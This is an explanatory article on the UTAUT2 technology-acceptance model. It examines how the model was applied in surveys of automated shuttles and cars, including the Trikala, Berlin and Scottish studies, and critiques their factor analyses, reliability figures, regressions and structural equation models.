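# The UTAUT2 technology-acceptance model applied to automated vehicles: what it explains and where it is weak

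## What does UTAUT2 claim, and why was it applied to automated vehicles?

UTAUT2, the second version of the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, is a questionnaire-based model of why people take up a consumer technology. Venkatesh, Thong and Xu proposed it in *Consumer Acceptance and Use of Information Technology* (2012) to explain why people keep using services on their phones. In the model, seven beliefs and attitudes, such as how useful, easy or enjoyable a person finds the technology, shape the intention to use it. Intention, habit and practical support then shape use. Since the mid-2010s, transport researchers have adapted the model to vehicles that do some or all of the driving, mostly before the public could buy one or routinely ride in one.

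Researchers cannot observe a belief such as "this is useful" directly, so they ask respondents how much they agree with several statements about it. Each statement is called an item, and the belief researchers infer from the answers is called a construct. They then estimate how closely people's scores on the constructs correlate with their intention.

Fitting the model to survey data produces two kinds of number. A path coefficient (β) measures the strength of one link with the other predictors held constant. For example, a β of .23 for enjoyment means that, among people who are otherwise alike, someone one standard deviation higher on enjoyment scores on average 0.23 standard deviations higher on intention. The variance explained (R²) is the share of the differences in intention between respondents that all the predictors together account for. Neither number measures how popular a technology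 is. R² can be high even when hardly anybody intends to use the technology, as long as the few who do also hold the matching beliefs. The arrows in the model represent causes, but a survey provides only correlations.

### Eight workplace models become one

UTAUT2 extends UTAUT, a model of why employees accept or avoid new software. By the early 2000s, research on that question had produced many competing models. Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003) set out to merge eight of them, with 32 constructs in all, in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*. According to the Technology Acceptance Model, the one most specific to computers, people intend to use a system that they find useful and easy to use. In the Theory of Planned Behaviour, which comes from general psychology, intention depends on a person's attitude to an act, the expectations of others and the person's sense of control over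 the act. The other six were the theory of reasoned action (from which planned behaviour grew), a hybrid of the Technology Acceptance Model and planned behaviour, a motivational model, a model of PC use, innovation diffusion theory and social cognitive theory.

To compare the eight models, the team followed 215 employees at four organisations that were introducing new systems. Use was voluntary at two of the organisations and mandatory at the other two. Employees answered questionnaires after training, then one month and three months after the system went live, and system logs recorded how long they used it. The models explained between 17% and 53% of the variance in intention. Many of the differences between them were only in name. For example, "perceived usefulness", "job-fit" and "relative advantage" all describe whether the system helps a person work faster or better. The merged model,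 UTAUT, kept four constructs: performance expectancy, effort expectancy, social influence and facilitating conditions. It explained 69% of the variance in intention in the same data and 70% among 133 employees at two further organisations.

Those two figures depend heavily on moderators, which are characteristics that change the strength of a link. UTAUT had four: age, gender, experience with the system, and whether use was voluntary. Usefulness mattered more to younger men, and ease of use mattered more to older women who were new to the system. Without the moderators, the model explained 27% of the variance in intention in the original organisations and 30% in the new ones. These percentages, like the 69% and 70%, are corrected for the number of predictors.

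### What changes when the user is a consumer

Venkatesh, Thong and Xu revised UTAUT in 2012 to cover consumers, who, unlike office workers, have no employer paying for the technology, training them on it or ordering them to use it. They kept the original model's four constructs, reworded them for private life and added hedonic motivation, price value and habit.

| Construct | Meaning | One of the 2012 items |
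|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | How useful a person expects the technology to be | "I find mobile Internet useful in my daily life" |
| Effort expectancy | How easy a person expects it to be to use | "I find mobile Internet easy to use" |
| Social influence | How far a person thinks that people who matter to them want them to use it | "People who are important to me think that I should use mobile Internet" |
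| Facilitating conditions | How far a person thinks they have the knowledge, resources and help they need | "I have the resources necessary to use mobile Internet" |
| Hedonic motivation | How enjoyable a person finds it | "Using mobile Internet is fun" |
| Price value | A person's weighing of the benefits against the cost | "Mobile Internet is a good value for the money" |
| Habit | How far use has become automatic through earlier use | "The use of mobile Internet has become a habit for me" |

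The 2003 study asked employees whether working with the system was fun, but it grouped those items under a broader "attitude toward using technology". UTAUT left attitude out because it had no direct effect on intention once usefulness and ease of use were in the model. UTAUT2 added enjoyment as a separate construct, hedonic motivation, in 2012, because research on shopping and entertainment software had found that consumers choose things for pleasure as well as for results. Which constructs should matter for a driverless shuttle depends on whether riding in one is more like using office software or playing a game.

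UTAUT2 includes price value because consumers pay for what they use. Venkatesh and colleagues give the example of text messaging in China, which became popular in good part because of its low price. The construct measures perceived benefits against cost, so an expensive service can score well if its benefits seem to outweigh what it costs.

Habit was the bigger departure, because the older models all explained use through intention. Venkatesh, Thong and Xu allowed repeated use to affect later behaviour in two ways. A commuter who checks e-mail on every journey may form a standing intention ("I read my mail on the train") that boarding the train triggers. Or boarding may trigger the action directly, without an intention.

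They also changed two things in the older part of the model. Facilitating conditions had been assumed to affect only use, because everyone in a firm gets much the same training and support. Consumers differ in their phones, their networks and the help available to them, so in UTAUT2 facilitating conditions also affect intention. Voluntariness was dropped as a moderator because consumer use is always voluntary, and a characteristic that never varies cannot moderate. In the 2003 data, social influence affected intention only where the employer required use, and only in the first months. Among the phone users of 2012, it predicted intention although their use was voluntary.

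### The model as two equations

With PE for performance expectancy, EE for effort expectancy, SI for social influence, FC for facilitating conditions, HM for hedonic motivation, PV for price value, HT for habit and BI for behavioural intention, the structure is:

BI = β₁PE + β₂EE + β₃SI + β₄FC + β₅HM + β₆PV + β₇HT + error

Use = γ₁BI + γ₂FC + γ₃HT + error

In UTAUT2, all seven constructs directly affect intention. Facilitating conditions and habit also directly affect use, while usefulness, ease of use, social influence, enjoyment and price value affect use only through intention. The original UTAUT omits facilitating conditions, enjoyment, price value and habit as predictors of intention, and habit as a predictor of use. Most vehicle studies stop at intention, so they test the model's predictors of intention but assume its predictors of use.

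The moderators enter by making the coefficients differ from person to person. If enjoyment counts for less as experience grows, then the fixed term β₅HM becomes (β₅ + β₈ × experience) × HM, with β₈ negative. The full model goes much further and multiplies a construct by gender, age and experience at once, which makes individual coefficients hard to read. The authors therefore also split the sample into groups and compared them:

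- Enjoyment had its strongest effect on intention among younger men with little experience, which fits the idea that novelty wears off.
- Price value and facilitating conditions weighed most with older women. Experience made no difference to the effect of facilitating conditions, against the authors' prediction.
- Habit was strongest among older men who had used the service for a long time.
- Intention predicted use less well as experience grew, as one would expect if habit takes over.

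### The 2012 test

For four weeks, a banner on a popular Hong Kong web portal for government services invited people to take an online survey, with a prize draw as an incentive. Respondents gave their phone and identity card numbers so that the researchers could remove anyone who answered twice. The survey produced 4,127 valid responses on the constructs and on intention. Four months later, 2,220 of the same people answered questions about their use. The researchers then excluded everyone who had never used mobile internet, because only users could answer questions about habit and experience. That left 1,512 people, 601 of them women, with a mean age of about 31 and an average of two years of experience.

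The 2003 study measured use from system logs, while the 2012 study relied on self-reports. Respondents rated how often they used each of six phone services (text messages, picture messages, ringtone and logo downloads, Java games, web browsing and mobile e-mail), from "never" to "many times per day", and the researchers combined the ratings into an index. The four months between the questionnaires make it less likely that respondents simply carried over a mood from one to the other, but the answers still depend on memory. Venkatesh and colleagues list self-reported use among their limitations, along with the young sample, the single technology and a city where mobile phones were unusually common.

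The headline result is that UTAUT2 explained 74% of the variance in intention and 52% of the variance in use, where the older UTAUT explained 56% and 40% in the same sample. The study also reports both models without moderators, and the picture changes a good deal:

| Model | Variance explained in intention | Variance explained in use |
|---|---|---|
| UTAUT, constructs only | 35% | 26% |
| UTAUT, with moderators | 56% | 40% |
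| UTAUT2, constructs only | 44% | 35% |
| UTAUT2, with moderators | 74% | 52% |

The changes to the constructs add nine percentage points to the variance explained in intention, and the moderators add another thirty. The moderated version has more than forty extra product terms, but in a sample of 1,512 that many terms would add only a point or two by chance, so the larger increase reflects something real in these data. It is harder to say whether that increase recurs elsewhere, because few researchers have looked. In *Meta-Analysis of the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT)*, Blut, Chong and colleagues, including Venkatesh, pooled 1,935 samples with 737,112 users. They complain that most applications left out the original moderators, and that the theory may have looked more robust than it was because so few people tested it as originally specified.

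The 2012 paper describes hedonic motivation as a more important driver than performance expectancy outside the workplace, but their coefficients were nearly equal (.23 and .21) in the version of the model without moderators. Habit had the largest coefficient, at .32.

### The vehicles

The term "automated vehicle" covers several quite different machines, and the beliefs that matter for one may be irrelevant to another. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from a large engineering association, sorts them into six levels according to the roles of the person and the system while a feature is switched on.

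| Level | SAE's name | Who drives while the feature is on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The driver | A car with emergency braking only |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The driver, with help on speed or steering | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system steers and controls speed; the driver supervises throughout | Combined lane-centring and cruise control |
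| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system, under set conditions; the driver must take over on request | A car that drives itself in motorway traffic |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system, under set conditions, with no need for a person to take over | Robotaxis |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system, wherever a person could drive | None in service |

Automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping aids that only nudge the wheel fall outside the levels because they do not take over any part of the driving for a sustained time. The levels apply to features, so one car can operate at Level 2 on one road and Level 3 on another. They also depend on the role the feature is designed to leave to the person, so someone who stops watching the road with cruise control on is still the driver.

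For the passenger or buyer, the large step is from Level 2 to Level 3. Level 2 requires the driver's constant attention, while Level 3 lets the driver look away as long as they take over when the car alerts them. Level 3 is useful because it frees the driver's time, but the handover is difficult.

Passengers on an automated shuttle never drive. These shuttles are small, slow buses without a driver's seat in the usual sense, which follow a set route, often with an attendant aboard. Nordhoff and colleagues (2018) describe them as feeding public transport over the last mile of a journey. They were meant to mix with ordinary traffic without special infrastructure, unlike driverless metros, which have run for years on their own tracks. A robotaxi, which a passenger hails for a fare, has no driver either, but it goes where the passenger asks within its service area. A Level 3 car is a large purchase,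 whereas someone deciding whether to take a shuttle may only be choosing between it and a ten-minute walk.

### Why researchers wanted a model before the vehicles were on sale

Cities considering automated shuttles and manufacturers developing Level 3 systems had to commit money years before they had regular customers, so they couldn't use sales to judge demand. In 2018, Nordhoff and colleagues cited a forecast that shuttles on fixed routes in restricted conditions might be released within three years. In the meantime, researchers had to rely on people's stated intentions. They needed a theory to explain those intentions, preferably in terms of factors that an operator or designer could change.

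*What influences the decision to use automated public transport* (Madigan, Louw, Dziennus and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 315 people who had used a demonstration shuttle in Trikala, Greece, to learn how to maximise acceptance of such vehicles. *Using the UTAUT2 model to explain public acceptance* (Nordhoff, Louw and colleagues, 2020) applied the model to 9,118 drivers in eight European countries, asking whether they planned to buy a Level 3 car once it was available. The study was part of L3Pilot, a European project on Level 3 cars. Cars with driver assistance were easier to study because they were already on the road, so *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues) could question people who drove them.

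UTAUT2 suited automated vehicles better than its predecessor because riding in a shuttle or buying a car is a private, voluntary choice that may be fun and has to be paid for. Researchers could also adapt its short, published questionnaire items by replacing "mobile Internet" with the name of a vehicle, and they could compare their results with a large literature.

UTAUT2 fits automated vehicles less well than it appears to. Everyone in the 2012 analysis already used the technology, and the intention items asked about *continuing* to use it. A driver who has never sat in a Level 3 car is answering a different question, based on expectations rather than experience. Experience can hardly serve as a moderator when nobody has any, and respondents have no habit to report, which is one reason vehicle studies usually drop habit. They often drop price value too. These studies therefore use the first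 equation without one or two of its terms, and commonly without its moderators. The 2012 figure most comparable to their results is the 44% for constructs alone, but that model also included habit, its strongest predictor.

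## How is the model turned into a study? The Trikala shuttle survey step by step

The Trikala survey shows how researchers get from the equation for intention to published coefficients, because Madigan and colleagues reported almost every step in between. They tested five of the seven constructs, leaving out price value because the shuttle was free and habit because it ran for only a few months.

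### The shuttle and its riders

Trikala, a city in central Greece, was one of seven European sites where CityMobil2, a project funded by the European Commission, put driverless shuttles into public service. Six ten-passenger shuttles ran in a dedicated lane through the city centre, on a 2.5 km route with eight stops. At the average speed of about 13 km/h, the whole trip would take around 12 minutes. An operator was always on board and could intervene.

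Between mid-December 2015 and late February 2016, staff of a local organisation, E-Trikala, asked people who had ridden the shuttle at least once to fill in a questionnaire on a tablet. It took eight to ten minutes, and respondents were not paid. The 315 people who completed it were aged between 9 and 65, with a mean age of 33, and 55% were male. On average they had ridden the shuttle 2.2 times, and only 14 had ridden it more than five times.

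These riders may not be typical even of the shuttle's own passengers. Antonakopoulou (2018), in *Implementing Automated Vehicles in Urban Public Transportation*, reports 12,138 passengers over 1,490 runs, presumably counting many people more than once. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on the project, 42% of users in Trikala rode two to four days a week, whereas in the other cities most people rode once to try the shuttle out. In the survey sample, 4% had ridden more than five times, which is hard to reconcile with the CORDIS figure unless the two surveys reached different people. The sample of 315 also excludes anyone who saw the shuttle and decided against boarding. The survey can therefore show how beliefs relate to intention among riders, but not how many people in Trikala would use such a service.

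### From constructs to items

Madigan and colleagues wrote 20 items for six constructs (the five predictors and intention), and respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The items refer to the shuttles as "ARTS", short for automated road transport system. For some items, the researchers changed only the noun in the mobile-internet questionnaire, so "Using mobile Internet is fun" became "Using ARTS is fun". For usefulness, they replaced daily life with travel: "I find the ARTS a useful mode of transport". They also added a fourth item on social influence, about whether the authorities would support the shuttles, adapted from a 2003 UTAUT item about the organisation's support. The team at E-Trikala translated the questionnaire into Greek, and two outside readers checked the translation.

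Each construct has several items because a respondent may misread a word or tap the wrong box, and averaging over items cancels part of that error. Madigan, Louw and colleagues (2016), in *Acceptance of Automated Road Transport Systems (ARTS)*, used an earlier version of the questionnaire at shuttle demonstrations in La Rochelle and Lausanne. Its only intention item asked whether people would use the shuttle if it were affordable, so a low answer could mean that they disliked the shuttle or doubted it would be cheap. The Trikala survey had three intention items, including "If ARTS become available permanently, I plan to use it".

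### Factor analysis: do the items group as intended?

If three items all reflect enjoyment, people's answers to them should correlate more strongly with each other than with their answers to items about something else. Factor analysis uses the correlations among all the items to find a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that could have produced them. It gives every item a loading on every factor. When the factors are uncorrelated, as they were in this analysis, a loading is the correlation between the item and the factor. Its square is the share of the item's variance that the factor accounts for, which is about half for a loading of 0.7 and about a tenth for a loading of 0.32.

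In a clean result, each item loads highly on the same factor as the other items for its construct and has low loadings on the rest. An item that loads on two factors is ambiguous. Costello and Osborne (2005), in *Best Practices in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, call an item cross-loading if it loads at 0.32 or higher on at least two factors.

Four of the 20 Trikala items did not load as intended. The items on getting help from others and on the authorities' support loaded most strongly on effort expectancy. An item on whether the shuttle was compatible with the respondent's other transport loaded on hedonic motivation. An item on reaching one's destination more quickly, written for performance expectancy, also loaded strongly on social influence. Madigan and colleagues deleted all four and reran the analysis on the remaining 16. This produced the six expected factors, with loadings from 0.51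 to 0.87.

Deleting items changed what the Trikala constructs mean, although the practice is routine and Venkatesh and colleagues had dropped two of theirs in 2012. "Usefulness" no longer includes speed, and no remaining item covers connections with other transport, which are the main purpose of a last-mile shuttle. Facilitating conditions was reduced to two items, on whether respondents had the knowledge and the resources to use the shuttle. Madigan and colleagues later interpreted the effect of that construct as a reason to provide the right road infrastructure, which neither item mentions. Two constructs had only two items each, and Costello and Osborne regard a factor with fewer than three as generally weak and unstable.

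Some of the trouble may have come from the rotation method. The data do not fix the position of the factors, so researchers rotate them until the loadings are easy to read. Madigan and colleagues used varimax, a rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated. Costello and Osborne, whom they cite for their procedure, advise social scientists to use rotations that let factors correlate instead, because attitudes usually overlap. The five Trikala predictors have correlations with each other of 0.33 to 0.69. Forcing uncorrelated factors onto overlapping beliefs can leave an item loading on several factors.

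The second analysis was also not an independent check, because it used the same 315 people whose answers had shown which items to delete. The sample was fairly large for a factor analysis, with almost 16 respondents per item. Costello and Osborne found that most published factor analyses had ten or fewer per item.

### Reliability: do the items agree?

The next check is whether respondents answer the items within a construct consistently. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1. *We Can Do Better* (2024), a primer on building attitude scales, explains it with a six-item scale. There are ten ways to split six items into halves of three, and alpha is the average agreement between the halves across all ten.

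When items have similar variances, a simple formula gives nearly the same number:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. With two items that correlate at 0.5, alpha is 0.67. With six such items it is 0.86, even though the individual items are no better. Researchers commonly look for an alpha of at least 0.70.

| Construct | Items written | Items kept | Alpha | Mean score (1–5) |
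|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | 3 | 2 | 0.77 | 3.62 |
| Effort expectancy | 3 | 3 | 0.89 | 3.92 |
| Social influence | 4 | 3 | 0.89 | 3.37 |
| Facilitating conditions | 4 | 2 | 0.84 | 3.91 |
| Hedonic motivation | 3 | 3 | 0.87 | 3.82 |
| Behavioural intention | 3 | 3 | 0.90 | 3.74 |

All six Trikala scales pass the reliability test, whereas those in the 2016 questionnaire had alphas of 0.55 to 0.69. The alpha formula implies that the two usefulness items in Trikala correlate at about 0.63.

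A high alpha does not prove that the items measure one thing. *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* explains that internal consistency is necessary for that but not sufficient. If people who enjoy the shuttle also find it useful, a scale combining six items on enjoyment with six on usefulness could easily reach 0.9. Alpha also doesn't show whether related scales are distinct. In Trikala, ease of use correlated at 0.69 with enjoyment, and a later section discusses whether people really hold separate beliefs about the two.

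### The regression

Each respondent now has one score per construct, and the researchers can estimate the equation. Multiple regression finds the weights that bring the predicted intention as close as possible to the stated intention over all 315 people. With every variable in standard deviations, the result was:

BI = 0.37 HM + 0.24 PE + 0.19 SI + 0.18 FC − 0.01 EE + error

Enjoyment had the largest coefficient, followed by usefulness, social influence and facilitating conditions. The coefficient for ease of use was indistinguishable from zero. Enjoyment and intention have the same standard deviation in this sample (0.74), so the enjoyment coefficient also applies to raw scores, and one more point of enjoyment goes with 0.37 points more intention.

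The sample size and the printed correlations imply a margin of error of roughly 0.1 either way on each coefficient. The coefficients for usefulness (0.24), social influence (0.19) and facilitating conditions (0.18) are therefore too close together to rank. Even enjoyment's lead over usefulness falls a little short of conventional statistical significance. There is fairly good evidence that four of the beliefs each add something and that ease of use adds nothing measurable.

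Madigan and colleagues entered the variables in three steps to see what each group added. They began with the five constructs. In the second step they added age, gender and number of rides, which raised the variance explained by half a percentage point, and none of the three had a significant coefficient. In the third step they tested the same three characteristics as moderators by adding their products with the constructs, and none of the products was significant. The researchers concede that 315 people may be too few to detect moderation effects, which are much harder to detect than main effects.

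The zero coefficient for age is easy to misread. Older riders reported lower intention (a correlation of −0.24) and gave lower scores on all five beliefs. Once the regression holds those beliefs constant, age adds nothing to the prediction, as one would expect if older people are less keen because they find the shuttle less enjoyable and less useful. Madigan and colleagues concluded that campaigns aimed at specific groups were unlikely to be needed, but their correlations suggest that older riders might be a group to target.

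### Where the 0.586 comes from

The five constructs together explained 58.6% of the variance in intention. Readers can reproduce this figure from the published results by multiplying each construct's coefficient by its correlation with intention and adding the products.

| Construct | Coefficient (β) | Correlation with intention (r) | β × r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic motivation | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.252 |
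| Performance expectancy | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.144 |
| Facilitating conditions | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.106 |
| Social influence | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.097 |
| Effort expectancy | −0.01 | 0.59 | −0.006 |
| Sum | | | 0.593 |

The sum matches the published 0.586 to within rounding. The rule works because the predicted intention is a weighted sum of the construct scores, so its covariance with stated intention is the sum of each construct's weight times its correlation with stated intention. This covariance equals the variance of the prediction because regression leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the predictors. Standardised intention has a variance of 1, so the variance of the prediction is the share explained.

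The last row of constructs looks odd. Ease of use correlates with intention about as strongly as usefulness does, yet it contributes nothing. The same arithmetic shows why. The correlation of ease with intention must equal its own coefficient plus the coefficient of every other construct times the correlation of ease with that construct:

−0.01 + (0.24 × 0.66) + (0.19 × 0.38) + (0.18 × 0.68) + (0.37 × 0.69) ≈ 0.60

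The observed value is 0.59. Almost all of the association comes from the overlap between ease and the other beliefs, especially enjoyment. Madigan and colleagues took the zero coefficient as grounds for leaving effort expectancy out of future studies of automated transport. That is sensible if the aim is only to predict intention. But the coefficient doesn't show whether making a shuttle easier to use would attract riders, because ease might be one of the things that make a ride enjoyable.

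The 58.6% measures how much better one can guess a rider's intention after seeing their other answers. Guessing the average intention of 3.74 for every rider would typically be off by 0.74 of a point, while using the regression equation would typically be off by 0.48. Many riders would still be half a point or more from the model's prediction.

The R² of 58.6% does not measure how keen riders were. It also does not show how well the model predicts behaviour, since the survey recorded no later rides. Each rider gave all their answers in one sitting, so a cheerful rider could have rated both enjoyment and intention higher, and some of the 58.6% may reflect that. The equation would probably do slightly worse with new riders, because its weights and items were both fitted to these ones.

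The 58.6% explained in Trikala is not directly comparable with the 44% that the constructs alone explained in the 2012 phone study, because the two studies differ in technology, respondents and sets of constructs. The rise from the 22% in La Rochelle and Lausanne is also hard to interpret, because the Trikala version had both more constructs and better scales. Noisy scales lower R² even when the underlying beliefs matter just as much, so the totals don't show how much of the rise came from the added constructs and how much from the better scales.

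### Structural equation models

Regression treats each person's average score as an exact measure of the belief. The scores contain measurement error, so correlations between them understate the correlations between the beliefs. An old correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' alphas. For enjoyment and intention in Trikala, that gives 0.68 / √(0.87 × 0.90), or about 0.77.

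A structural equation model (SEM) deals with the problem during estimation. Its measurement model expresses each item as a loading times its construct, plus an error. Its structural model links the constructs to each other, as in the UTAUT2 equations. Most of the vehicle studies in the following sections estimate such models with one of two methods, which differ considerably even though both are called SEM.

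Covariance-based SEM estimates the loadings and the paths together, adjusting them until the correlations the model implies among the items are as close as possible to those in the data. The 16 Trikala items have 120 correlations. A measurement model with six correlated constructs has to reproduce all of them from 31 numbers (16 loadings and 15 correlations between constructs), so it may not match the data, and fit indices measure the mismatch. A good fit means that the data do not contradict the model, but a model with some of the arrows reversed may fit just as well.

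Partial least squares SEM (PLS) is closer to ordinary regression. It scores each construct as a weighted average of its items, runs regressions between the scores, revises the weights, and repeats until they settle. It handles complicated models well, and Venkatesh and colleagues chose it in 2012 because they had so many product terms to estimate. Because the scores are built from imperfect items, PLS does not fully remove measurement error and tends to give smaller paths between constructs than the covariance-based method does on the same answers. A β of 0.40 from one method is therefore not quite equivalent to a β of 0.40 from the other. PLS is also a weaker test of whether the model as a whole is wrong, because it aims to explain variance in the outcome.

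Both methods let a construct be an outcome and a predictor at once, which a single regression cannot do. In an invented example, ease of use makes a shuttle seem more useful, with a path of 0.5, and usefulness raises intention, with a path of 0.4. Ease of use also has a direct effect on intention of 0.05. Its indirect effect is the product of the two steps, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects, 0.25, which is the number an operator thinking of simplifying the boarding procedure would want. When several routes lead from one construct to another, researchers multiply the paths along each route and add the results. A direct and an indirect effect can also have opposite signs and cancel out.

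The coefficients from the Trikala regression measure only direct effects, so ease of use could have a sizeable total effect despite its near-zero coefficient. Researchers have since reanalysed the same answers with paths between the beliefs, but the total effects they calculate depend on the direction they assume for each path. If finding the shuttle useful leads people to rate it as easier to use, rather than the reverse, ease of use has no indirect effect through usefulness. The correlation between the two beliefs would be the same in either case, so it cannot be used to determine the direction.

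## What explains the intention to use automated shuttles?

In most surveys of automated shuttles, people intend to use a shuttle if they expect it to be useful. Where researchers also asked about enjoyment, it was the strongest predictor among the UTAUT2 beliefs. Ease of use adds little once the other beliefs are accounted for. Together, these beliefs explain between 22% and 72% of the variation in intention, depending on the survey. Much of that range probably comes from differences in questionnaires and statistical methods rather than differences among passengers.

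### La Rochelle and Lausanne

Before the shuttles ran in Trikala, CityMobil2 tested them in La Rochelle, France, and Lausanne, Switzerland, where Madigan and colleagues questioned 349 people between February and June 2015. The vehicles held up to 12 people, kept an operator on board and travelled at about 12 km/h among pedestrians. They followed a 1.7 km tourist route in La Rochelle and a 1.6 km route linking a metro station with workplaces and campuses in Lausanne. Respondents needed only to have encountered the shuttle in operation at least once, so some had probably never ridden it.

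The team tested only the three beliefs that predict intention in the original UTAUT. Performance expectancy had the largest coefficient (0.29), followed by social influence (0.23) and effort expectancy (0.12), and together they explained 22% of the variance in intention. Answers did not depend on the city, and age, gender and experience did not change how strongly any of the beliefs predicted intention. Social influence was measured with a single item because the team dropped the second, which loaded poorly on its factor.

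The figure was low compared with results for office software, but close to the only earlier result from a car. According to Madigan and colleagues, Adell applied UTAUT in 2010 to a system that helps drivers keep a safe speed and distance. The model explained 20% of the variance in intention, and ease of use had no effect. Madigan and colleagues concluded that UTAUT was missing some factors that matter in transport, and proposed comfort, perceived safety and enjoyment as candidates.

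### Did the new constructs cause the jump to 59%?

The Trikala survey added enjoyment and facilitating conditions, and the variance explained rose to 59%. Madigan and colleagues published the correlations for Trikala, which are enough to calculate the regression with fewer constructs and so check whether the new ones account for the rise. In the table below, the first and last rows are published results, and the middle two are calculated from those correlations.

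| Survey and constructs | Variance explained in intention |
|---|---|
| La Rochelle and Lausanne: usefulness, ease of use, social influence | 22% |
| Trikala: the same three | about 49% |
| Trikala: enjoyment and facilitating conditions only | about 50% |
| Trikala: all five | 59% |

With only the three original constructs, the Trikala model would have explained about 49% of the variance in intention. The added constructs, enjoyment and facilitating conditions, therefore contribute only about 10 of the 37 percentage points of improvement. On their own, these two explain as much as the original three, but the five constructs overlap so much that whichever group enters the model second adds little explanatory power.

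Better scales account for part of the 27-point gap between the two surveys on the same three constructs. The usefulness and ease scales in La Rochelle and Lausanne had alphas of 0.66 and 0.69, and social influence and intention had one item each. One round of answers isn't enough to calculate a single item's reliability, so correcting for measurement error requires assuming a value. The correction narrows the gap to about 19 points if that reliability was 0.7, and to about 11 if it was 0.6.

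The rest of the difference could have several causes. The 2015 intention item also reflected people's guesses about the fare. Everyone in the Trikala sample had ridden the shuttle, while some people in the earlier sample may only have seen it go by. The Trikala items are also worded so similarly that it is easy to give the same answer to all of them. The 22% is therefore poor evidence that UTAUT misses something important about shuttles, and the 59% is poor evidence that enjoyment was what it missed.

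### The Trikala answers analysed again

Nordhoff, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Interrelationships among predictors of automated vehicle acceptance*, reanalysed the same 315 riders' answers to the same 16 items, so their finding that enjoyment is the strongest predictor is not independent confirmation. They replaced the regression with a covariance-based structural equation model that included paths between the beliefs. They also added how often people used cars and public transport, how quickly they took up new technology, and how often they had encountered or ridden the shuttle.

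In their first model, the direct paths to intention are 0.48 for enjoyment, 0.37 for usefulness, 0.21 for facilitating conditions and 0.12 for social influence. The model explains 72% of the variance in intention, compared with 59% for the regression on the same people. Some of the difference comes from the method, which corrects for measurement error, and some from the extra predictors. Of those predictors, only car use had a significant direct path to intention (−0.16). Riders who drove more often had a weaker intention to use the shuttle than riders who drove less but held the same beliefs about it.

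Public transport use had no effect, but that result deserves little weight. Respondents were supposed to report how many days a week they used it, but the recorded answers go up to 85.

The main claim of the reanalysis is that ease of use affects intention through usefulness. In the first model, riders who found the shuttle easier to use also found it more useful (0.66), and usefulness raised intention (0.37), an indirect effect of 0.24. But the direct effect of ease of use on intention was −0.23, which nearly cancels the indirect effect and leaves a total of 0.02. So although the model contains the indirect path, an operator could not expect more riders from simplifying boarding.

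The negative direct path from ease of use to intention would mean that, among riders who find the shuttle equally useful and enjoyable, those who find it easier to use are less inclined to use it. That is hard to believe, and the path was not statistically significant. Unexpected negative signs often appear when predictors are highly correlated, and ease of use correlates at nearly 0.7 with both enjoyment and facilitating conditions.

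Nordhoff and colleagues base the mediation claim on a second model, in which the effect of social influence varies with a rider's openness to new technology. In that model the negative path becomes significant (−0.29) and the variance explained in intention rises to 86%, but the model no longer fits the data. A common fit index, on which 1 is perfect and the team wanted at least 0.90, fell from 0.96 to 0.66, so the first model is the better guide.

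The assumed direction of causation also affects which belief looks important. Social influence has a small direct effect on intention, but the first model puts it at the start of the causal chain, where it also affects usefulness, enjoyment and facilitating conditions. With these indirect effects included, its total effect is about 0.5, at least as large as enjoyment's. Most of that total would disappear if the causation ran the other way, because people who enjoy the shuttle assume that their friends would approve of it.

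### A campus shuttle in Berlin and full-size buses in Scotland

The Berlin study comes closest to an independent test with riders. *A structural equation modeling approach for the acceptance of driverless automated shuttles* (Nordhoff, Malmsten and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2018 survey of 340 people who had ridden a shuttle called Emily on an office campus. Emily carried up to 12 passengers at no more than 13 km/h, and a steward steered it around obstacles by hand. Respondents answered on a six-point scale.

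The team first tested the four original UTAUT constructs. Usefulness was the strongest predictor of intention, and ease of use, social influence and facilitating conditions had no significant effect. They then added trust, willingness to share the shuttle with strangers, and two constructs from diffusion of innovations theory: trialability (whether people can try something before adopting it) and compatibility (how well it fits their existing needs and routines). Compatibility became the strongest predictor, and usefulness was no longer significant. Trust and willingness to share also had significant effects.

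Usefulness may still matter. The usefulness scale asked whether shuttles would be useful for the respondent's daily travel, and the compatibility scale asked whether using them fits "the way I like to travel". Someone whose commute would be well served by the shuttle has reason to agree with both. The compatibility items are probably the more precise measure of the same thing, because they relate the shuttle to the person's own trips. In Trikala, the one item on compatibility with other transport was dropped after the factor analysis, so that model could not show an effect of compatibility. The Berlin model did not include enjoyment, so we can't tell whether enjoyment would have been the strongest predictor there too.

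The CAVForth project in Scotland planned something closer to an ordinary bus service, with five full-size automated buses running at up to 50 mph over a 14-mile route into Edinburgh and a safety driver on board. In autumn 2021, before the service began, Rahim, Fonzone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Attitudes towards Automation*, surveyed 1,054 passengers from the bus operator's mailing list. They used an extended Technology Acceptance Model, which included many of the same beliefs as UTAUT, to explain how early people would start using the buses. About 52% counted as early adopters, 29% as late adopters and 19% as reluctant or unwilling.

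Anxiety was the strongest predictor, measured by how uncomfortable people felt about the bus driving itself at night, in bad weather or through roundabouts. A factor that combined enjoyment with trust was second, followed by usefulness and then worries about safety and security. Ease of use had no significant effect. The model classified 79.6% of respondents correctly when it included these attitudes. It classified 54.9% correctly with only age, gender and experience of vehicle automation, hardly better than the 52% from calling every respondent an early adopter.

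Being willing to be an early user also doesn't mean intending to travel more. Nearly 60% of the Scottish respondents expected to use the bus about as often as before, 22% more often and 19% less often.

More recently, Wang, Shui and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for ease of use when they applied the Technology Acceptance Model to automated bus rapid transit, which uses larger, high-capacity buses. Perceived ease of use had the weakest influence on intention, behind how advanced people thought the technology was, their attitude to using it, its usefulness and its safety.

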